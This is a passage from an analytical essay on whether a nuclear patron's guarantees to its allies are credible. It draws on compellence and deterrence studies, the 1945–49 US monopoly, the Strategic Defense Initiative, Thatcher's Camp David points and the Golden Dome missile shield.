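Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) examines about 210 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to do something, such as give up territory. Strategists call this compellence, as opposed to deterrence. The paper counts a threat as successful if the target met the demands without large-scale fighting. States with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20 percent of the time and states without them about 32 percent.

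Sechser and Fuhrmann thought the reason was that nuclear weapons are bad at seizing things and using them would have serious consequences for the user, so a target doubts that a state would use them merely to get its way. Kroenig (2013) attacked their dataset in a blog debate. It is a poor test of his theory, because most of the targets had no nuclear weapons. It is also a poor test of guarantees, because it excludes threats meant to deter an attack, such as an American threat to defend Japan if China attacks it.

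The same two scholars were much less sceptical about protection. In a 2014 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, they found that states with a defence treaty with a nuclear power were less likely to become targets of violence. Stationing nuclear weapons on the protected state's soil added little to this effect. Neither finding shows how many weapons the patron needed.

During a crisis, a patron may have to switch from deterring an adversary to compelling it. If Russia seized an Estonian town overnight, NATO would have failed to deter it and would have to compel it to leave. Sechser and Fuhrmann's pessimistic result about compellence would then be relevant, which is one reason an ally should prefer a patron that can prevent such a seizure.

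Sechser complains in *Militarized Compellent Threats* that the standard crisis data, which Kroenig, Fanlo and Sukin all used, don't separate deterrence from compellence. Kyle Beardsley, a political scientist, warns in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* that some results may also depend on which state researchers label the challenger. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, they could label the United States the challenger because it demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles, or the defender because the Soviet Union had upset the status quo by sending them.

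The data also record whether the patron got what it wanted, which is not always what its allies wanted. The Suez crisis of 1956 counts as an American success because the United States headed off a threatened Soviet intervention in Egypt. Britain and France, whom Washington had just forced to withdraw, did not remember it as a success. The Cuban crisis is famous as an American victory, and the United States had about eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. But Kennedy also secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, a NATO ally, without consulting the Turks.

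When the Korean War began in 1950, the United States had about 300 nuclear bombs and the Soviet Union about five, a ratio of 60 to 1. The war might look like a failure because the United States tried to unify Korea and could not, but to South Korea, which still exists, it looks like a success. Fanlo and Sukin changed how they classified the war's outcome in two of their checks, and each case matters a great deal at such high ratios.

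Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied crises from 1900 to 1980 in which one state tried to protect another. They measured whether the protected state stayed safe, which is closer to what an ally wants to know. Carnegie Endowment quotes their conclusion that seeking nuclear superiority was unlikely to be the most effective way to protect America's friends. But many of their cases came from before 1945, when no state had nuclear weapons, so they had few from which to estimate the effect of superiority.

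### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The closest precedent for a disarming lead is the four years after Hiroshima, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. All these studies leave that period out or include very little of it. The crises Kroenig studied had a nuclear-armed state on each side, and Fanlo and Sukin left non-nuclear states out of their main analysis.

| Year | American bombs | What happened |
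|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | The United States destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | 9 | Soviet troops leave northern Iran, and Moscow stops pressing for bases in Turkey |
| 1947 | 13 | Communists tighten their control of Poland and Hungary |
| 1948 | 50 | Communists seize power in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union blockades West Berlin |
| 1949 | 170 | The blockade ends, twelve states found NATO, and the Soviet Union tests its first bomb |

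There is little direct evidence that the US nuclear monopoly caused the Soviet retreats of 1946, though it may have. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum over Iran, but historians have found no record of one. The monopoly also didn't stop Stalin from doing what he wanted in countries his army already occupied.

The American nuclear monopoly also failed to prevent a challenge in Berlin. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city, where more than two million people lived. General Lucius Clay, who commanded American forces in Germany, wanted to send an armed convoy, but Truman decided to supply the city by air. In July he also sent about 60 B-29s to Britain. This was the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, but none of the planes he sent had been modified to carry atomic bombs. Stalin may have known how small the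 American stockpile was, since Donald Maclean, a British diplomat spying for him, had been working on atomic matters in Washington.

Soviet pilots harassed the transport aircraft but didn't shoot them down, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted. American nuclear superiority may explain why he kept the pressure well short of war, but it didn't stop him from starting a blockade against the only nuclear power in the world, and Truman avoided a fight as well.

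Truman's caution makes sense if C was very large. Soviet forces in Germany greatly outnumbered Western ones. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from overrunning western Europe. If the value to the United States of saving West Berlin (V) was 3 and the harm to it from a land war (C) was 4, Truman would avoid the war however safe Chicago was.

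Western Europeans knew that the United States was safe from nuclear attack but still wanted a treaty. Ernest Bevin, Britain's foreign secretary, began pressing Washington for one in early 1948. American war plans at the time called for Western troops to retreat from most of the continent while bombers attacked the Soviet Union. France's prime minister, Henri Queuille, said in early 1949 that America would surely come back to free an occupied western Europe, but that next time it would probably be "liberating a corpse". He doubted that help would arrive in time, and a smaller L would not have brought it sooner.

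Winston Churchill took a more favourable view of nuclear superiority. In March 1949 he told an audience in Boston that only the American bomb had kept Europe from falling under communist rule, as Czechoslovakia had. He may have been right, but the absence of an attack is weak evidence of deterrence. The Soviet Union had recently lost some 27 million people in the Second World War and may not have wanted another war whether or not America had the bomb.

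Unlike Truman's America, an AI leader with a disarming lead would probably have excellent conventional forces, so C would be low and help might arrive early. In that respect, the monopoly years understate how believable its guarantees would be. But Truman knew that the Soviet Union couldn't hit back with nuclear weapons because it had none, while a president relying on AI would have to believe that his forces could find and stop hundreds of them.

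### Which theory fits each grade of lead

A conventional lead does not change L, so Jervis's argument applies in full. The lead can make the guarantee more believable only by improving the patron's chances of winning the battle. *Threading the Needle* also gives nuclear superiority only a limited role in crises. It warns that a state facing better conventional forces may adopt an "asymmetric escalation" posture, threatening to use nuclear weapons early in a conventional war. That could cancel the gain. In the earlier example, better drones and planning raised the risk the patron would tolerate from 2 to 4 percent, enough for it to fight when the actual risk was 3 percent. If the adversary's new posture raised the actual risk to 5 percent, the patron would stay out again.

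If the patron has a damage-limiting lead, whether Jervis's or Kroenig's theory fits better depends on the adversary. Against Russia, the patron could stop most of the warheads and still lose most of its large cities, so Jervis's theory is safer to rely on. Against North Korea, L could fall far enough for Kroenig's reasoning to hold. The warhead studies don't refute that reasoning, because they didn't measure how much damage the stronger state would suffer.

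By Fanlo and Sukin's explanation, a US promise to defend South Korea should deter Kim Jong Un, because he would give up little by leaving the South alone. But if he thought the United States meant to use its lead to overthrow him, backing down would no longer save him, and he might run almost any risk. A patron that wants a damage-limiting lead to strengthen its guarantee therefore has to convince the adversary that it will be left alone if it doesn't attack.

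Jervis's argument does not cover a lead large enough to disarm the adversary, because he assumed that each side could devastate the other. Kroenig's logic applies most strongly to such a lead, although none of the crises he studied resembled that situation. Only the losses expected in a conventional war would deter the patron, but the Berlin blockade suggests that an adversary might still challenge it over something not worth those losses.

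## Do the patron's defences cover its allies?

A damage-limiting lead would make the patron's cities safer, but not necessarily its ally's. A president who feared less for Chicago might be more willing to defend Hamburg, but also more willing to risk a war that destroyed it. Western European governments faced this problem in the 1980s, after Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles.

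### Star Wars and its European critics

In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, his televised speech of 23 March 1983, Reagan (1983) granted that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades. He wanted scientists to find a way to stop long-range missiles before they landed on American or allied soil. He also insisted that no new technology could separate the allies' safety from America's, so the White House had evidently foreseen the objection that missile defence might do so. The research programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars.

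Many Soviet missiles could reach western Europe but not the United States. As long as a nuclear war in Germany might spread to the United States, the Americans had a strong reason to prevent any war there. If both superpowers had missile shields, they might fight in Europe and leave each other's territory alone. Couve de Murville had described roughly that kind of war to the American ambassador in 1961. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister, worried that the United States might deploy a shield alone and so decouple itself from western Europe, according to an account on her foundation's website.

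Britain and France also worried about their own nuclear forces. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, as amended in 1974, limited each superpower to 100 interceptors, and the Soviet Union had put its interceptors around Moscow. If the United States abandoned the treaty, the Soviet Union could build more. If Soviet defences then stopped 90 percent of warheads, about 1,000 of some 10,000 American long-range warheads would get through, but only three or four of the few dozen on a British submarine would. Britain had already spent about £1 billion on decoys and other changes to get its missiles past the existing defences.

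A Soviet shield would have weakened the American guarantee too. Moscow's expected loss from an American strike would have fallen along with Washington's expected loss from a Soviet one.

### Four points at Camp David

Margaret Thatcher visited Reagan at Camp David on 22 December 1984, a few days after meeting Mikhail Gorbachev, who was not yet the Soviet leader. Gorbachev had told her that the Soviet Union would answer SDI with missile defences of its own or, more probably, new offensive weapons.

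The American record of Thatcher's talks with Reagan, the White House's *Cold War* (1984), shows her supporting research into missile defence but doubting almost everything else about it. She said that even if a shield were 95 percent successful, the remaining weapons would kill more than 60 million people, and she asked whether the Soviets could overwhelm it with more missiles. She says much the same in the British record, the National Security Archive's *Record of a Meeting Between the Prime Minister and President Reagan* (1984). She also thought that abolishing nuclear weapons, Reagan's ultimate aim, would make conventional war more likely. That was a greater worry for Britain, which was within reach of the Soviet army, than for the United States.

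Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, replied that she was assuming deterrence by retaliation could last. He thought it might not, because Soviet missiles were becoming more mobile and carrying more warheads.

Thatcher later recalled jotting down four points while talking to McFarlane. She announced them that afternoon at a press conference (Thatcher archive, *Press Conference after Camp David talks*). First, the West would seek balance, not superiority. Second, its treaty obligations meant it would have to negotiate before deploying any shield. Third, the overall aim was to strengthen deterrence. Fourth, arms talks should seek security with fewer offensive weapons on both sides.

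The second point was probably the most useful to Britain, because it required negotiations before the shield could move from research to deployment. It gave the allies no veto, though, and Thatcher told reporters that only the superpowers would take part in the talks. The first point is harder to reconcile with the formula. A shield good enough to cut L sharply would have been a form of superiority, so Thatcher was asking the patron to forgo something that might have made its promises more believable. She thought the existing arrangement had kept the peace in Europe for almost forty years and saw no reason to risk it.

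Her foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, was more openly sceptical in a speech in London on 15 March 1985. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain voices Europe's qualms about US strategic defense plans* quotes his warning against "a new Maginot Line of the 21st century" that cheaper countermeasures could outflank. Howe made a better but less noticed point that defences should strengthen the American guarantee from the start of their deployment, not only once complete. A half-built shield would leave the patron almost as vulnerable as before while giving the adversary a reason to act before it was finished. More than a year later, the government told the House of Lords that his questions still needed addressing, according to Hansard (1986), the parliamentary record.

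Other European governments were divided, sometimes internally. A speaker in Hansard (1985) called West Germany's position the least unfavourable in NATO. The West German government wanted the superpowers to cooperate on defences and warned against anything that might impair the alliance's "strategic unity". But the country's president, Richard von Weizsäcker, criticised SDI at an Anglo-German conference. The Spectator (1985) reported that nobody there was prepared to defend the programme seriously. François Mitterrand's government in France refused to join and promoted a European civilian research programme instead.

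Britain joined the research in December 1985. The defence secretary told the Commons that British policy still rested on the four points (Heseltine, 1985, *1985 Statement on the Strategic Defence Initiative*). West Germany signed an agreement in March 1986. Both governments wanted contracts for their companies, and taking part also gave them a better view of a programme they could not stop.

### Why a safer patron might be a better one

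Supporters of SDI thought, contrary to the Europeans, that a shield over American cities would make the American guarantee more believable. De Gaulle had doubted the guarantee because Soviet missiles could destroy those cities. Supporters saw little reason for an ally with that complaint to object to a shield, since a president whose cities were protected would have less to lose by keeping his word, and Moscow would know it.

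Even a missile defence that let some missiles through might help protect allies. The Soviet Union could threaten to fire two or three missiles at an undefended United States unless it abandoned Germany. If the United States had even an imperfect defence, Soviet planners could not be sure that any of those missiles would arrive. They would have to fire many more to be more confident, which would invite much heavier retaliation. The Spectator (1985) considered the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze's case for SDI so persuasive that readers might wonder "what all the fuss is about".

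Both sides could be right under the formula. In the earlier example, the patron had V at 5, C at 1 and L at 100, so its tolerable risk was 4 percent. Suppose the ally would lose 20 if the adversary conquered it, 5 in a conventional war that saved it, and 100 in a nuclear war. By a similar calculation, it should prefer fighting to surrender as long as the chance of nuclear war is below (20 − 5)/100, or 15 percent.

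| | Patron's loss in a nuclear war | Ally's loss in a nuclear war | Patron's tolerable risk | Ally's tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 100 | 100 | 4% | 15% |
| Shield over the patron only | 20 | 100 | 20% | 15% |
| Shield over both | 20 | 20 | 20% | 75% |

Without a shield, at a risk of 10 percent, the ally would fight but the patron would stand aside, which was de Gaulle's complaint. A shield over the patron alone would reduce the patron's loss, as Reagan's supporters said, but not the ally's, as the Europeans said. That removes de Gaulle's complaint but creates a new one, because at a risk of 18 percent the patron would fight a war that the ally would rather avoid by giving in.

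The patron's shield could still benefit the ally if it made war less likely. If the chance of nuclear war over a decade fell from 2 percent to 1 percent, the ally's expected loss would fall from 2 to 1, although a war would harm it just as much. But Powell's model suggests that a fairly good shield could make nuclear crises more dangerous. If the chance of war instead rose from 2 percent to 3 percent, the ally's expected loss would rise to 3 while the patron's fell from 2 to 0.6, so the patron could sincerely call the shield a success even though its ally was in more danger.

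### Reykjavik, and the shield that never arrived

In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to abolish all ballistic missiles within ten years. They even discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that the United States keep SDI research in the laboratory for those ten years, Reagan refused, and the talks collapsed.

The allies had not agreed to any of this. Thatcher later said that hearing how far the Americans had been ready to go was like an earthquake. Britain was buying Trident submarine missiles from the United States, and a ban on ballistic missiles would have left it without them while the Soviet army stayed where it was. She went back to Camp David the next month and got Reagan to reaffirm both NATO's reliance on nuclear deterrence and the Trident sale. Although Europeans distrusted the shield, Reagan's refusal to trade it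 away had saved the missiles they relied on.

Most European critics had feared that an America protected by a missile shield would be careless about nuclear war in Europe. At Reykjavik they learned that a president who hoped for a shield might also give up the nuclear weapons that protected Europe. A patron with an AI lead might also be tempted to give up weapons that protect its allies, since it would have other ways to defend itself.

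SDI never produced a working shield. A teaching edition of Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983) puts spending on it at more than $60 billion by the end of the century. Bill Clinton's administration ended the programme under that name in 1993. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and built a much smaller defence, mainly against North Korea. Thatcher had become an advocate of missile defence by 1998, when she argued for it in a speech reissued as *Deterrence is Not Enough* (2022).

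Thatcher's four points lasted no longer than the Strategic Defense Initiative. When asked in 1996 whether the Americans had dropped them, the British government answered that the points had related to "the then" initiative (Hansard, 1996). An ally that secures conditions on one missile defence programme should therefore expect to negotiate again over the next.

The United States did not decouple itself from Europe in the 1980s, but this is weak evidence that the fear of decoupling was unfounded. American cities remained exposed to attack throughout the decade, so nobody saw how a president would behave if the country were shielded.

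### Missiles that a homeland shield would miss

A missile flying 10,000 kilometres from Russia to the United States climbs more than 1,000 kilometres and takes about half an hour. A missile flying 500 kilometres, roughly the distance from Kaliningrad to Berlin, climbs about 125 kilometres on an ordinary arc and lands in just over five minutes. Some missiles, such as Russia's Iskander, fly lower still and can manoeuvre in the thin air.

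America's homeland interceptors are based in Alaska and California and hit long-range warheads in space, midway through their flight. They are too far away to defend Europe, and Russia's Iskander missiles fly too low for them to intercept.

Interceptors in orbit have a different problem, which is that short-range missiles burn out sooner. The interceptors are meant to hit a missile while its motor is burning, and a fast long-range missile burns for about three minutes. If detecting the launch and deciding to fire takes one minute, an interceptor travelling at 4 kilometres a second has two minutes left and can reach a missile 480 kilometres away. If a short-range missile burns for only 80 seconds, the interceptor has 20 seconds and can reach only 80 kilometres. To cover the same area against the short-range missile, the patron would need 36 times as many satellites, and the missile might still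 be too deep in the atmosphere to hit.

AI could shorten the initial one-minute delay. If it cut the delay to ten seconds, the reach against the long-range missile would grow to 680 kilometres, and the patron would need only half as many satellites. But part of the delay comes from waiting for the missile to rise above the clouds, and software can't shorten that wait much. The low altitude of shorter-range missiles would remain a problem however fast the computers were.

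Short-range missiles are in some ways easier to stop than long-range ones, because they are slower and usually carry fewer decoys. Ukrainian crews have shot some down with American Patriot interceptors. However, a Patriot battery has to be near whatever it protects. Even if each battery covered everything within 20 kilometres, a generous assumption against ballistic missiles, Poland would need about 250 to cover the whole country, while the US Army has about 60.

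### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

Golden Dome, the missile shield that Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, has the same gap. In his order, the Federal Register's *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), Trump promises to defend American citizens and infrastructure against any foreign aerial attack on the homeland, including attacks by Russia or China. A separate section orders a review, after the homeland shield is designed, of how to improve regional defences and supply allies with more American equipment. That could be valuable to Poland or Japan, but it does not extend Golden Dome to either country.

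The near-term plan is much narrower than the order. General Michael Guetlein, the programme's head, said in September 2026 that the first stage would defend against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation", according to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon plans to finish this stage by 2028, mostly by connecting equipment it already has. A second stage, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Trump had expected the whole system to be "fully operational" before he left office in January 2029, according to PBS News' *Trump's Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

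Guetlein expects to spend $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, put the cost at $1.2 trillion over 20 years in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). The figures are for different systems. The Pentagon had not released its design and refused to brief the budget office, so the office based its estimate on its own design, which broadly matched the order.

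That system includes 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten missiles at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), from the think tank FPRI, points out that the size of such a fleet depends on the threat. If the number grew in proportion, engaging 100 missiles launched together would take 78,000 interceptors, close to the 100,000 that Pimpale proposes.

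The orbital layer makes up about 60 percent of the total cost, so each additional missile engaged would cost about $72 billion. Even if AI cut that figure tenfold, it would still be about $7 billion, far more than a missile costs. Other layers would stop some missiles too, but Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) quotes the budget office's conclusion that the system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

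We can learn little from the tests so far about how well the shield would work. AMAC's *Golden Dome Missile Shield Passes First Tests, Targets 2028 Launch*, an article from a conservative advocacy group, reports that Guetlein says two successful tests showed sensors, communications and weapons working together, but that the details are classified. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for the orbital interceptors. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports that flights are expected to begin in 2027, with an attempt to destroy a missile in flight expected in 2029.

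Budget cuts may delay this. In November, a Senate committee's draft bill cut deeply into a $17 billion request for Golden Dome (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The programme's deputy director said the same week that work was continuing with money already committed (Minadeo, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

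Officials have been vague about AI's role in the shield. Edwards (2026), in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*, quotes Guetlein calling it "layered, integrated, and automated" and the Pentagon's research chief listing AI among the innovations it would use. The obvious job for AI is to combine data from many sensors and assign an interceptor to each target within seconds.

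If the first stage works, South Korea has the most to gain, because North Korea has so few warheads. Poland and Japan have less reason to expect a bolder president, because their main adversaries could overwhelm the planned shield.

### What the allies have done

Canada has the best geographical case for being covered by American missile defences, since missiles from Russia or China would probably cross its territory on their way to the United States. In May 2025 Trump said that Canada was welcome to join Golden Dome but must "pay its fair share", according to TRT World's *Canada in talks with US to join Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ missile defence*. The next day Prime Minister Mark Carney's office confirmed that it was discussing the shield with Washington. Trump soon said that joining would cost Canada $61 billion, or nothing if it became an American state. A government might reasonably wonder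 how far it could rely on protection offered on those terms.

In January 2026 Trump said that the United States needed Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom, and that the island was vital for the Golden Dome missile shield. The Danish and Greenlandic governments refused to give it up. The United States already had a missile-warning radar there, so Denmark was helping to protect American cities without getting a shield over Copenhagen. In a CSIS panel, published as *Golden Dome One Year In*, a speaker noted that homeland missile defence depends heavily on bases and access that allies provide. Allies could use this dependence to bargain for coverage of their own.

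European governments have mostly looked to regional defences. Germany launched the European Sky Shield Initiative in 2022, and more than 20 countries have joined it to buy air and missile defences together. Japan is helping the United States develop an interceptor for hypersonic weapons, which glide and manoeuvre on their way to a target. South Korea is building its own layered defences, but North Korea can hit Seoul with artillery alone.

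Golden Dome could also compete with these defences for equipment. Seck (2026) reported in *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* that the Army had earmarked an air defence unit for the project. That unit could not protect an ally abroad while it was defending the United States.

### What to ask about a shield

The protection an ally gets from an interceptor depends on which of the ally's cities it can cover, which missiles it can stop and whose officers decide when to fire it. Existing systems differ widely on these points.

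| System | Area covered | Missiles it is meant to stop | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in Alaska and California | The 50 American states | A small number of long-range missiles | The United States |
| Aegis Ashore bases in Poland and Romania | Much of NATO Europe | Missiles from the Middle East | American crews, as part of NATO's missile defence |
| THAAD battery in South Korea | Much of the south, but not Seoul | Short- and medium-range missiles | The US Army |
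| Arrow 3 in Germany | Germany and some neighbouring territory | Longer-range missiles that leave the atmosphere | Germany |

Poland hosts American interceptors, but the United States did not design them to protect Poland from Russia. Germany can fire its Arrow interceptors without US approval, but they work only above the atmosphere, so they could not stop a low-flying Iskander missile.

Control of the interceptors also matters before a war starts. In 2025 the United States moved Patriot batteries from South Korea to the Middle East for several months before returning them. It had good reasons, but an ally that depends on its patron's interceptors has to consider whether they would be there when it needed them.

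Interceptors would run short in a large attack, so someone has to decide in advance which places to protect first. An automated shield would apply those priorities within seconds, leaving an ally no time to object. In his order for Golden Dome, Trump told the Pentagon to submit a "prioritized set of locations" to defend against nuclear attacks on cities. An ally that expects to benefit from the shield should ask whether any of its cities are on the list.

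## Interests or capabilities: what has decided past crises

A missile shield affects L, but an ally also has to estimate V, the value that the patron puts on saving it.

Many strategists think V matters most. According to their balance-of-interests argument, the side that cares more about a dispute will run more risk and so usually prevail. This is bad news for allies next to the adversary. Suppose the adversary values the disputed territory at 9 and the patron values it at 5, while each would lose 1 in a conventional war and 100 in a nuclear one. The adversary's tolerable risk is 8 percent and the patron's is 4 percent, so the adversary can hold out longer. *The State of Deterrence in Europe and Asia* (2022), a report by the Dutch think tank HCSS, describes Russia and China as highly motivated to establish and protect spheres of influence in their own regions. Barack Obama reasoned similarly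 about Ukraine, which he thought mattered more to Russia than to the United States.

The state nearer to a contested region does not always care more about it. Huth and Russett (1984) point out in *What Makes Deterrence Work?* that western Europe was presumably worth much more to the United States as a prosperous and willing ally than it would have been to the Soviet Union as a devastated and sullen conquest.

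The opposing view is that the forces in the disputed area decide the outcome. An adversary that can take a province in two days may not care how much the patron values it, because the patron would arrive too late to defend it. The patron would then have to fight a longer war, with greater losses, to get the province back.

### What the studies of past crises found

Huth and Russett tested both views on 54 attempts to protect a threatened state, starting in 1900. Huth's *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988) used a revised list of 58 crises going back to 1885. He counted deterrence as a failure if fighting killed more than about 200 people, or if the attacker got its way by threats alone, as Germany did with Czechoslovakia in 1938. Signorino and Tarar's *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (2006) tested the same reasoning with a statistical model of the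 attacker's and defender's decisions.

| Did it affect the outcome? | 1984 study | 1988 study | 2006 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military balance | Only the local balance | Local forces, and troops available within months | Yes |
| Defender's nuclear weapons | No clear effect | No clear effect | Yes |
| Trade with the threatened state | Yes | No clear effect | Yes |
| Alliance with the threatened state | No clear effect | No clear effect | Yes |

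The military balance mattered in all three studies. Huth concluded that a defender deters best when it can deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. However, the first two studies share most of their cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

*The Sources of Threat Credibility in Extended Deterrence* (Danilovic 2001), which examined deterrence among major powers from 1895 to 1985, gives the balance-of-interests argument more support. Danilovic measured each power's interest in the region where a dispute took place and found that it strongly affected both whether a crisis began and how it ended. But a power's interest in a region may not show how much it cares about a particular ally there. The United States, for example, could care a great deal about Europe but rather little about Estonia.

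Fearon (1994) argues in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* that treaties, like nuclear superiority, may have most of their effect before a crisis begins. An attacker that threatens an ally despite a treaty has probably accepted the risk that the patron will fight, so it will be hard to deter. This explains the results of the two early studies better than the conclusion they seem to support, that alliances are useless. Danilovic's result is valuable partly because she also studied how crises began.

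Fearon interprets the evidence on nuclear weapons in much the same way. After 1945, defenders with nuclear weapons succeeded in 12 of 15 crises, while defenders without them succeeded in only 2 of 9. But two of the 12 successes were British warnings to Guatemala over Belize, and Fearon found at most two cases in which a nuclear threat might have made the attacker back down. He thinks nuclear powers did well because few states challenged them over anything they obviously cared about. *The Extended Deterrent Value of Nuclear Weapons* (Huth 1990), however, found that nuclear weapons help to protect an ally from a state that has none, which revised Huth's earlier result. Russia and China both have nuclear weapons, so this finding offers little reassurance to a US ally that fears either of them.

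An ally would most like to know whether the patron fought when deterrence failed. Fearon took the 24 failures in Huth's data and correlated the defender's decision to fight with four measures of its interest. The correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, were 0.45 for trade, 0.44 for being close to the threatened state, 0.17 for an alliance and −0.20 for arms deliveries. With so few cases, a correlation must exceed about 0.4 to stand out from chance, so only trade and closeness qualify, and only barely. The 1984 study had found that an alliance and the target's military value were associated with a decision to fight, but trade was not. The negative figure for arms may also be chance, but Fearon suggests that a patron sometimes sends weapons because it doesn't want to send soldiers. The Soviet Union had armed Vietnam heavily but did not fight for it when China attacked in 1979.

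### Did the attackers mean it?

In *Deterrence* (1990), the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein rejected most of these cases, arguing that Huth and Russett often had no good evidence that the attacker intended to attack or that the defender intended to defend. If Moscow never planned to invade Turkey in 1946, for example, the United States did not deter it from doing so. Fearon reports in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) that Lebow and Stein accepted only ten of the cases and counted at most two as successes. Huth and Russett had counted 34 successes in 58 cases.

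Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, replied that documents about intentions often don't exist, so they had relied on what governments said and did. For Turkey, they used British intelligence reports of Soviet troop movements. They also objected that Lebow and Stein wanted to study only attackers with serious intentions, who are the hardest to deter, so their list would contain few successes. Fearon makes the same point. A later reanalysis, *Practicing Coercion*, found that Lebow and Stein's own data supported deterrence theory more strongly than Huth and Russett's did.

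Lebow and Stein were still right that the coding is fragile. They note that Huth and Russett counted the Berlin blockade of 1948 as a success for American deterrence, while another well-known study counted it as a failure. Both labels are defensible, since Stalin blockaded the city but didn't seize it. HCSS's *Dancing in the Dark* (2023) argues that researchers still lack the data to support key claims about deterrence and have proposed few better ways to measure it. An ally should therefore treat the military balance and the patron's interests as the two best-supported influences, without trusting any estimate of how much each matters.

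### Berlin 1961 and Cuba 1962

Two of the most famous nuclear crises are missing from Huth's list. Huth and Russett said they left out the Cuban missile crisis because they studied attempts to prevent the use of force, whereas the United States was objecting to the presence of missiles.

In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened to give East Germany control over the routes into West Berlin by the end of the year. President Kennedy called up reservists, asked Congress for another $3.25 billion for defence and said that Western troops would stay. In August East Germany closed the border and began to build the Berlin Wall. Kennedy didn't try to stop it, and in October Khrushchev dropped his deadline. A year later Kennedy blockaded Cuba to make Khrushchev remove the missiles he had sent there.

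| | Berlin 1961 | Cuba 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet warheads | About 9 to 1 | About 8 to 1 |
| Stronger conventional forces nearby | Soviet Union | United States |
| Main American aim | Keep West Berlin | Remove the missiles |
| Main Soviet aims | Stop East Germans leaving, push the West out | Protect Cuba, put missiles near the United States |
| Result | West Berlin stayed Western, and the Wall stayed up | The missiles left, and Cuba's government survived |

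The nuclear balance was nearly the same in the Berlin and Cuban crises, so it can't explain why the United States got more of what it wanted in Cuba. The balance of interests might explain it, because each side kept what it seems to have cared about most. But local forces might explain it equally well, since the Soviet army could protect the Berlin Wall and the US Navy could stop ships in the Caribbean. The two explanations are hard to separate because states tend to care most about nearby places and to keep most of their troops there.

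West Berlin is the best evidence that local forces do not decide everything. It had about 11,000 Western troops, and the Soviet Union had several hundred thousand in surrounding East Germany, but Khrushchev did not take the city. Perhaps he believed Kennedy cared enough to fight for it. He may also have feared American nuclear superiority, or never wanted West Berlin enough to risk any war.

Neither theory easily explains the Cuban crisis if we treat the Soviet Union as the patron. Lebow and Stein note that Moscow sent the missiles partly to deter an American invasion. Kennedy promised not to invade, and no American invasion followed. The Soviet Union had thus protected an ally nearly 10,000 kilometres from Moscow and 150 kilometres from Florida, despite having fewer warheads than the United States and weaker local forces. Kennedy may not have intended to invade anyway, in which case he gave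 up little by promising. The comparison can show that a theory is incomplete but not which one is right, because it covers only two crises, with the same two leaders in both, and there are at least three explanations.

### How to estimate a patron's stake

An ally can't observe how much its patron values it, but it can see what the patron spends to protect it and what the patron would lose if the ally fell.

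| Evidence | What to find out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | Could they affect the battle, and how quickly could they leave? | They may be there for another region |
| Trade | What would the patron struggle to replace? | Total trade includes goods it could buy elsewhere |
| Treaty terms | What must the patron do, and how much notice must it give to withdraw? | The wording may leave the decision to the president |
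| Public opinion | Does support survive a question about casualties? | People may answer differently in a real crisis |
| Money spent | How much spending would stop if the patron gave up this ally? | Old bases show what the patron valued in the past |

Evidence about troops needs the most careful interpretation. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) argues, against Schelling, that a tripwire force too small to change the local military balance does not deter aggression. A larger force is better evidence of V because it costs more, but it also makes a successful defence more likely.

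Huth and Russett cite a 1976 study of public opinion which found that Americans were more willing to give military help to countries that were closer to the United States and traded more with it. A formal alliance seemed to make little difference. The study is half a century old, so an ally would want current polls, preferably ones that repeat the same question every year.

The ally should then compare itself with the patron's other allies, and with countries the patron did or did not fight for in the past. It should also ask how much the adversary would sacrifice for the same territory. These comparisons might support a range for V, though not an exact value. If V is between 2 and 6, C is 1 and L is 100, the patron's tolerable risk is between 1 and 5 percent. An ally that thinks the actual risk is 3 percent doesn't know whether the patron would fight, and should plan for both possibilities.

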